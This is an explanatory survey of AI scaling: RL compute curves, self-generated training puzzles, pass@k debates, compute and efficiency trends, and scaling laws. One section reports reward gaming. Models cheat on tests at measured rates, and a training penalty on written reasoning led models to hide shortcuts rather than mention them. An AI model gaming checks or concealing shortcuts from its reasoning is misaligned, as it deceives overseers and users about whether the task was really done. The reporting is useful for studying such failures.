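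Training a model is a one-time cost, but answering questions costs money every time. o1's AIME score rose by 19 points when the model generated 1,000 answers to each problem instead of one.

### How far more RL helps

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested whether the first part of an RL run can predict the rest. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. They fitted this curve to the share of held-out problems solved:

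R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

C is the RL compute, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B the steepness of the curve. With made-up values of R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours, the score is 40% after 5,000 GPU-hours. The next four doublings of compute add 6.7, 5.3, 3.6 and 2.1 percentage points.

The ScaleRL training recipe followed such a curve closely. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run correctly predicted the score at 100,000. The curve's ceiling varied with the recipe. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, while repeated runs differed by only about two points. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of its RL compute. Allowing longer reasoning slowed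 early progress but raised the ceiling.

The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes prediction easier. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted two curves to shorter runs, one with a ceiling and one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. The two curves were often almost identical over the fitted range. When training continued to nearly twice the compute, a model trained on mathematics mostly followed the curve without a ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. Forecasts from short runs can therefore be accurate for the next doubling of compute without showing where progress will stop.

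The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that each unit of compute improves a model much less when used for RL than when used at answering time. By Ord's reading of the two o1 charts, 100 times more answering-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that RL would need about 10,000 times more compute to go from 20% to 80%. This figure is rough, since the exact slope gives a factor of about 4,300. A later OpenAI chart fits Ord's figure better, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

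Ord attributes the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 to RL starting from almost no compute. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once RL and pre-training use equal amounts, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord judged that xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025, and expected later gains from reasoning to depend mostly on expensive compute used when the model answers.

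Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is weak, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts have few data points. Better training recipes can also change how steeply performance rises with compute. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, performance rose more than twice as steeply with ScaleRL as with GRPO, though the study used far less compute than OpenAI did.

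Epoch AI agrees that RL works largely by making longer reasoning useful, but estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of three in those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

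Epoch AI's objections weaken Ord's estimate of the slope but do not affect the arithmetic of RL's share of the total. Further tenfold increases in RL are no longer cheap for a developer that already spends as much on RL as on pre-training. How much these increases improve a model depends on recipes and training tasks that the largest developers do not publish.

### Language models that set their own problems

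RL from verifiable rewards needs problems to train on, which people usually write or collect. AlphaZero avoided this limit by playing against itself, so each improvement also gave it a harder opponent. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) adapted the idea to language models by having one model both invent programming puzzles and solve them.

Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, one of which is missing. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A computer runs the code to confirm that the puzzle is valid and to check the solution. Solving a puzzle earns a reward, and so does inventing a useful one:

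reward for the puzzle = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the share of attempts that solve the puzzle. A puzzle that the model solves in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one that it solves in seven of eight gets 0.125. Puzzles that it always or never solves get no reward, because the solver can't learn from them. As the solver improves, the model has to invent harder puzzles to keep getting rewards.

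A model with 7 billion parameters practised only on code puzzles it wrote itself, yet its average mathematics score rose by 10.9 points. A version with more programming in its earlier training improved by 15.2 points. Averaged over mathematics and coding, the method beat earlier models trained with RL on tens of thousands of problems selected by people.

"Absolute zero" describes only the RL stage, since the models had already learned from human text. Models that started out more capable gained more: programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. The method checks answers by running code, so it does not carry over to tasks without an exact check, such as writing essays. The reward also measures only a puzzle's difficulty, so it does not favour puzzles that teach something useful for other tasks.

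### Does RL add abilities or bring out existing ones?

RL makes correct answers more frequent, but the model may already have been able to produce them. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a base model (the model before RL) solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@100 is almost 100%. If RL raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% but lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@100 falls to 50%.

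In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but worse when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. This held for mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. They concluded that RL helps a model find solutions the base model could already produce more efficiently, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve.

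Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model could solve. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, they found that the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because the code has to pass several tests.

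Other results suggest that RL can also bring out correct answers that the base model rarely gives. Cheng and colleagues trained a model with RL on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved. Its pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The same training lowered pass@1024 on AIME 2024. Shen and colleagues found that on easy chess puzzles, RL mainly strengthened moves the model already preferred, but on hard ones it also brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent.

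*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. For example, if a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it solves the problem in about one attempt in three.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that models used on 240 questions. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 attempts. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified model of reasoning, RL can widen or narrow the range of solved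 problems just by changing how often a model picks each strategy.

Part of the disagreement over whether RL gives models new abilities is about the word "new". A base model gives a tiny probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts it could write almost any solution. But a user who makes only 100 attempts is very unlikely to see a solution that appears once in a million, so RL that makes it common adds an ability in practice. The experiments support the narrower claim that RL on small and medium-sized models often works by reweighting what they can already do. They do not establish a limit for the largest models, which are trained with far more RL on many more kinds of tasks.

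### Results and reward gaming in late 2026

By December 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. A single agent would have needed about 100 years to do the same amount of work, so the result relied on a very large amount of answering-time compute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

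On November 24, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. As Andreas Maier explained that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, multiplying two very large n × n tables of numbers takes about n²·²⁵ operations and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Mathematics suits these systems particularly well because a proof checker can verify the result, no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

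When checks are imperfect, RL also reinforces ways of passing them without doing the task, which is called reward hacking or reward gaming. A program that returns the expected outputs for a few weak test cases earns the same reward as one that works. Models can behave similarly in use. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published test results from 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These large differences suggest that developers can reduce cheating considerably, though the rates include only detected cheating.

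Penalising models for mentioning shortcuts can make the shortcuts harder to detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

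## Growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Many forecasts of AI progress start from two trends. Developers use more compute for each new model, and better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Estimates of growth in training compute now agree fairly well, at four to five times a year. Estimates of efficiency gains range from about two to six times a year, with wide margins of error, and recent experiments suggest that these gains partly depend on the growth in compute.

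### How to estimate training compute

Pre-training a language model takes roughly this much compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP, and computing the gradients takes about 4 more. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, some 600,000 times as much as AlexNet's.

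If a developer does not disclose N and D, researchers can work from the hardware instead:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated training compute either by counting operations directly or by multiplying training time by the hardware's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that speed a program achieves in practice. The two methods can agree closely. AlexNet trained for about 5.5 days, or 475,000 seconds, on two graphics cards that could each do 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second. With OpenAI's assumed utilisation of 33%, this gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting the operations directly gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷.

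Other estimates are rougher, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. For Google's 2016 translation system, OpenAI had to guess how much more compute the commercial version took than the published one. It multiplied the published figure by 32, midway between 10 and 100 on a logarithmic scale.

### Why OpenAI's trend was too steep

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a 7-fold increase. If the compute estimate at one end of the series were off by a factor of three, the doubling time would still be between 3.1 and 3.7 months.

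The choice of systems mattered much more. OpenAI used only 15 systems, while *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used 123 and found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. The paper also found that from late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few large companies trained models with about 100 times more compute than was usual at the time. Compute for these large-scale models then doubled roughly every 10 months.

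OpenAI's series began with ordinary models and ended with large-scale ones, so it included this one-time 100-fold jump. Training compute in the series grew 300,000-fold in 62 months, which is about 18 doublings, and the jump accounts for 6.6 of them. Spread over the full 62 months, the rest took about 5.3 months each, close to what Sevilla and colleagues found for ordinary models.

The distinction between the two groups is uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale models by intuition, had fewer than 20 of them, and said that their slower growth might be noise. But growth in the largest training runs did pause after AlphaGo Zero. They cite a calculation by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, in 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Under OpenAI's trend, it would have used several hundred times as much.

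Later estimates are close to the slower rate. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows that training compute for notable models has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, slightly below the 5× a year that Epoch AI finds for leading language models since 2020.

OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 11.5× a year. Over six years, this multiplies compute by 2.4 million, while growth of 5× a year multiplies it by about 15,600. Extending OpenAI's trend for six years would therefore have overshot a 5× trend roughly 150-fold.

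A cost estimate in 2018 would have given some warning that this growth could not last. The largest training runs then used hardware worth a few million dollars. If chips gave 1.5 times more computation per dollar each year and runs did not get longer, six more years of 11.5× growth would have raised the hardware cost from $5 million to about $1 trillion, which was OpenAI's figure for the whole world's yearly spending on hardware. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, but wrote that past trends were not enough to predict how long.

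### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Under the hardware formula, growth in training compute can come from more chips, faster chips or longer training. A developer that doubles its number of chips, switches to chips 1.5 times as fast and trains for 1.7 times as long uses 5.1 times as much compute.

Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training leading models rises 3.5× a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates give 5.2× a year, almost exactly the growth in training compute. Performance per dollar changed little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

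It is less clear how the extra spending divides between more chips and longer runs. According to Epoch AI's model database, larger clusters have been the most important source of growth since 2018. However, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that the computing power behind frontier runs grew only 2.4× a year, including the effect of faster chips. If total compute grew 4 to 5× a year over the same period, longer runs and better utilisation must have added a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 each year, which would make them at least as important as extra chips. Runs can't keep lengthening at this rate for long, because if their length doubled every year, they would soon last longer than a model stays competitive.

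### Methods, data and compute in a network from 1989

Gains from better methods are harder to measure than growth in compute, because new models usually also use more data and larger networks. A 2022 experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy separates these factors on a very small scale. Karpathy rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. The original training took three days on a workstation, while Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop, nearly 3,000 times faster. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy used similar ones from the MNIST collection.

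| Version of the network | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 methods, 7,291 training images | 82 |
| Cross-entropy loss instead of squared error | 87 |
| Also a newer form of gradient descent | 72 |
| Also training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Also neurons switched off at random during training, and a simpler neuron function | 32 |
| 1989 methods, 50,000 training images | 54 |
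| New methods, 50,000 training images | 24 |

Newer methods alone cut the errors by 61%, and additional data alone cut them by 34%. Together they cut them by 71%, slightly less than if each had kept its full effect. Using extra compute to make more passes through the same images brought no substantial improvement with the 1989 methods. The new methods did need some extra compute, because the best version made 80 passes instead of 23. With so few errors, small differences such as 82 versus 87 may be due to chance.

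Karpathy then ran out of easy improvements. Many later inventions help mainly in much larger networks, and a larger network would have needed far more computing power than LeCun's team had in 1989.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Karpathy's experiment measures how much better methods lower the error. Algorithmic efficiency instead measures how much less compute they need for the same performance.

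The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to retrain old and new networks and compare the compute they need. Hernandez and Brown used this method to find the 44-fold gain in image recognition, which corresponds to a doubling every 16 months. The most efficient network, EfficientNet, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. The result depends on some arbitrary details, such as when training stopped. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. Efficiency improved much faster in translation, where a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 LSTM system with 61 times less compute.

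Researchers can also estimate algorithmic efficiency from published results, without retraining models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, evaluated on text from Wikipedia and newspapers. It fits a formula in which a model's loss depends on its parameters, its training tokens and its publication date. The date stands in for better methods, because it captures how much lower the loss is for a newer model than for an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of data.

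By this estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), a gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). Combining the ten best-fitting versions of the formula widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that a similar method applied to image recognition gave a halving time of 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25.

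The intervals are wide partly because methods and compute improved at the same time, so their effects cannot be fully separated. The formula also counts better training text as better methods. It covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and written reasoning.

A higher estimate comes from the framework behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on one scale by combining their scores on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute F like this:

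capability = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimates of k come from Meta's Llama models, because each generation contains models of several sizes trained with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

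This figure is very uncertain because it depends on k. The first two Llama generations give 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Its larger versions gained less from their extra compute, so more of the overall progress is attributed to better methods. The researchers trusted the Llama 3.1 result less but saw no strong reason to exclude it, and including it gives a range of 1× to 50× a year. A second calculation, which followed the models with the best methods rather than the highest capability, gave 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×. Benchmark scores also include gains from training after the pre-training stage, which may explain part of the difference from the 2024 estimate.

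Models vary so much in efficiency that any single rate of improvement is only an average. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Improvements shared across the field made training 7.5 times more efficient over this period, or roughly 3.5× a year, but two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. The compute of the best-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute, and found that better methods mattered more for small models.

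### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade.

Most of the inventions helped only a little. Newer ways of encoding word order, normalising values inside the network and adjusting the step size each reduced the compute needed by less than half. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the gain from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold.

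The switch from LSTMs to transformers was different, because its benefit grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes larger models and more training. Extending the two curves gives a factor of 77 at the compute levels of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023. The 2017 figure fits well with the 61-fold gain that Hernandez and Brown found in translation.

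Gundlach and colleagues then estimated the total gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 for a model at 2023's level of compute:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The factor of 3.7 comes from a 2022 change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Like the transformer, this change helps more at large scale. The factor of 2.6 covers all the other changes included in the estimate. Because the gains multiply, each one's share of the total is calculated using logarithms. The transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the transformer and the 2022 change together account for 88%. For a small model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period was only about 20-fold.

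The total is sensitive to extrapolation, since the 2023 compute level is about 100,000 times that of the experiments. Changing the difference between the slopes of the LSTM and transformer curves by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, which is within this range, but they attributed only a factor of 7.2 to the transformer. Their formula assumed that the transformer reduces loss by a fixed percentage, so it could not represent a benefit that grows with scale, and they may have attributed part of that benefit to the passage of time.

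The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains a transformer that uses only part of its network for each token, and repeats this every year with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, even though its design doesn't change, but that the design gives it a constant 2× advantage over a standard transformer.

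### Effective compute

Effective compute is a model's training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. It measures how much compute that year's methods would have needed for the same result. Hernandez and Brown multiplied OpenAI's 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute between 2012 and 2018. In the 2024 study of language models, a million-fold growth in compute and a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency give a 22-billion-fold increase between 2014 and 2023.

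| Study | What it holds fixed | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7× | not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on web text, at 2023 compute | 2.1× | 1.8× to 2.6× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning | about 3.5× | not given |
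| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 1× to 50× |

Uncertainty about efficiency gains is a much larger source of error in a forecast of effective compute than uncertainty about the growth of training compute. With training compute growing 5× a year, effective compute grows 10× a year if efficiency improves 2× annually, and 30× if it improves 6×. Over five years, these rates multiply effective compute by 100,000 and 24 million respectively, a 243-fold difference. The uncertainty in compute growth, between 4× and 6× a year, leads to a less than 8-fold difference over the same period.

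Forecasters often treat efficiency as a separate trend that continues at a steady rate. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply annual growth factors of 1.5× for better hardware, 2.5× for growing investment and 3× for better algorithms. They round the product down to 10× a year, or 10 billion× over a decade. They acknowledge that each factor is uncertain, but the multiplication still assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if investment slowed.

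If efficiency gains depend on scale, they will slow when growth in compute slows. The estimated 63% yearly gain over LSTMs is based on compute growing about 4.1× a year. If the advantage over LSTMs follows a power of compute, it would grow only about 15% a year once compute growth fell to 1.5× a year. Effective compute would then grow 1.7× a year, while a forecast that kept the 63% rate would predict 2.4×.

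Forecasters also risk counting the same gain twice. A forecaster might multiply compute by an efficiency trend that starts with LSTMs, then use the result to predict performance from a curve fitted to transformers. That curve already includes the benefit of training transformers at larger scale, so the forecast counts part of the growth twice.

Despite these problems, the evidence suggests that efficiency kept improving after developers adopted the transformer. The 2024 estimate shows no slowdown after 2018. The two most recent estimates in the table, which are also the highest, mainly cover years when nearly all large language models were transformers, so a switch from LSTMs cannot explain them. Better training data and reinforcement learning could explain them, but Gundlach and colleagues tested neither. Nobody has yet measured whether the gains from these two sources also grow with scale.

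## Scaling laws: predicting performance from compute

A forecast based on growing compute also needs a way to convert compute into performance. Scaling laws do this with formulas that researchers fit to small training runs and extend to larger ones. They have accurately predicted the loss of large language models, in one case from models that used 10,000 times less compute. Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict, although the methods improved between 2023 and 2026.

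### Power laws

Most scaling laws are power laws, which have this form:

y = a × x⁻ᵇ

In a power law, y = ax^(−b), multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor too. Suppose b = 0.5 and a network has an 8% error rate after training on 1 million examples. Its error rate would be 4% with 4 million examples and 2% with 16 million. Taking logarithms of both sides of the equation gives log y = log a − b log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope −b on a log-log plot, where both axes are logarithmic.

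In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues looked for power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained networks on a small fraction of each dataset, then roughly doubled the fraction at each step, searching for the best network size each time. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

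In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data, but much more slowly than theory predicted. Most theoretical work gave an exponent of 0.5 or 1, while the measured exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35. For translation the exponent was about 0.128, so halving the error takes about 225 times as much data. Better network designs lowered the error at every data size but did not increase the exponent. In later experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found an exception in the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

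### Kaplan, Chinchilla and the split between size and data

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted a separate power law for each factor that could limit the loss:

| Limiting factor | Exponent | Effect of doubling it on the loss |
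|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | −5.1% |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | −6.4% |
| Compute, divided optimally | 0.050 | −3.4% |

With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. The network's shape had very little effect on the loss. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending extra compute mainly on size. For ten times the compute, their formula gives a model 5.4 times larger and a training text only 1.9 times longer. Many developers followed this approach. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but, like GPT-3, was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

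Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found instead that the best model size and the best amount of training text both grow roughly as the square root of compute. Ten times the compute therefore calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute at nine levels and trained models of many sizes at each. Loss was clearly lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones saw too little text.

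The disagreement came partly from the step size in gradient descent, which training programs usually reduce during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of all lengths. If researchers measure a run planned for 130 billion tokens after only 20 billion, the steps are still large, and the loss is higher than in a run planned for 20 billion from the start. This made short runs look worse than they needed to be, and Hoffmann and colleagues argue that it contributed to the advice to favour model size over data. They also used larger models, mostly with over 500 million parameters, and found that the relationship between compute and the best model size bends slightly, so a straight line fitted to small models mispredicts the best size for larger ones.

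DeepMind researchers tested their result by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, while Gopher answered 60.0% correctly. Chinchilla was also cheaper to run. The two models differed slightly in other ways, including their optimiser and mix of training text, but the gains were consistent across most tests.

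### Working through the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted one formula for the loss as a function of the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives:

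L = 1.69 + 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)⁰·²⁸ = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The next table divides extra compute equally between size and data.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
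| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.026 | 0.062 | 1.78 |

Increasing compute tenfold lowers the loss by less than 4%. Perplexity, the effective number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among, falls from 6.9 to 6.5.

The published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each loss from the colour of a dot. The published formula fitted these points badly and implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the original paper's other two methods supported about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. One of that paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, inflating the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

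The corrected formula is:

L = 1.817 + 482 / N⁰·³⁴⁸ + 2,085 / D⁰·³⁶⁶

The corrected formula restores the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. It predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 with ten times the compute. The published and corrected formulas give similar predictions near the data but diverge further out. At 1,000 times Chinchilla's compute, the published formula predicts a loss of 1.78, which is below the corrected formula's minimum of 1.82 for any amount of compute. That minimum has a standard error of 0.03, so even this difference is uncertain, and the long-run limit can remain poorly known even when a formula fits hundreds of training runs.

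Developers often depart from the 20-to-1 ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio is optimal only for minimising the loss at a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on far more text takes more compute to reach the same loss but less to run, which matters when millions of people use it.

### Why small changes in loss can matter

A large gain in ability can produce only a small drop in loss, because the loss is an average over all the tokens in a text. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the result of a calculation, and a model's probability for the right result rises from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only ln 9 / 1,000, or about 0.002, though the model now usually gets the calculation right. By the published formula, Gopher's loss should be 1.99, about 0.05 above Chinchilla's, yet Chinchilla scored over seven points higher on MMLU.

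Conversely, a model can lower its loss by predicting common phrases slightly better without improving at anything a user cares about. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) cites several studies in which a lower loss did not reliably mean better performance on tasks.

### Emergent abilities

Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero until 13 billion parameters, then jumped. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion scored clearly above it.

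If a score stays at zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, extrapolation predicts that it will stay there, even if more compute would raise it. Researchers made this kind of mistake with Word in Context, a test of word meanings on which GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's left-to-right design was the cause, but Google's PaLM, which also reads from left to right, later did better than chance with 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, because better data or training can produce it in a smaller model.

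Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden appearance of new abilities usually comes from the scoring rule. Many tests give a point only if the entire answer is right. If an answer has ten steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | All ten steps correct |
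|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The average number of correct steps rises steadily, while the all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. A model with 60% accuracy per step has a better than even chance of solving none of 100 problems and so appearing to have no ability.

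Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 and related models do two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test problems, even the small models scored above chance when a perfect answer was required. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave a point only if the model ranked the correct option first.

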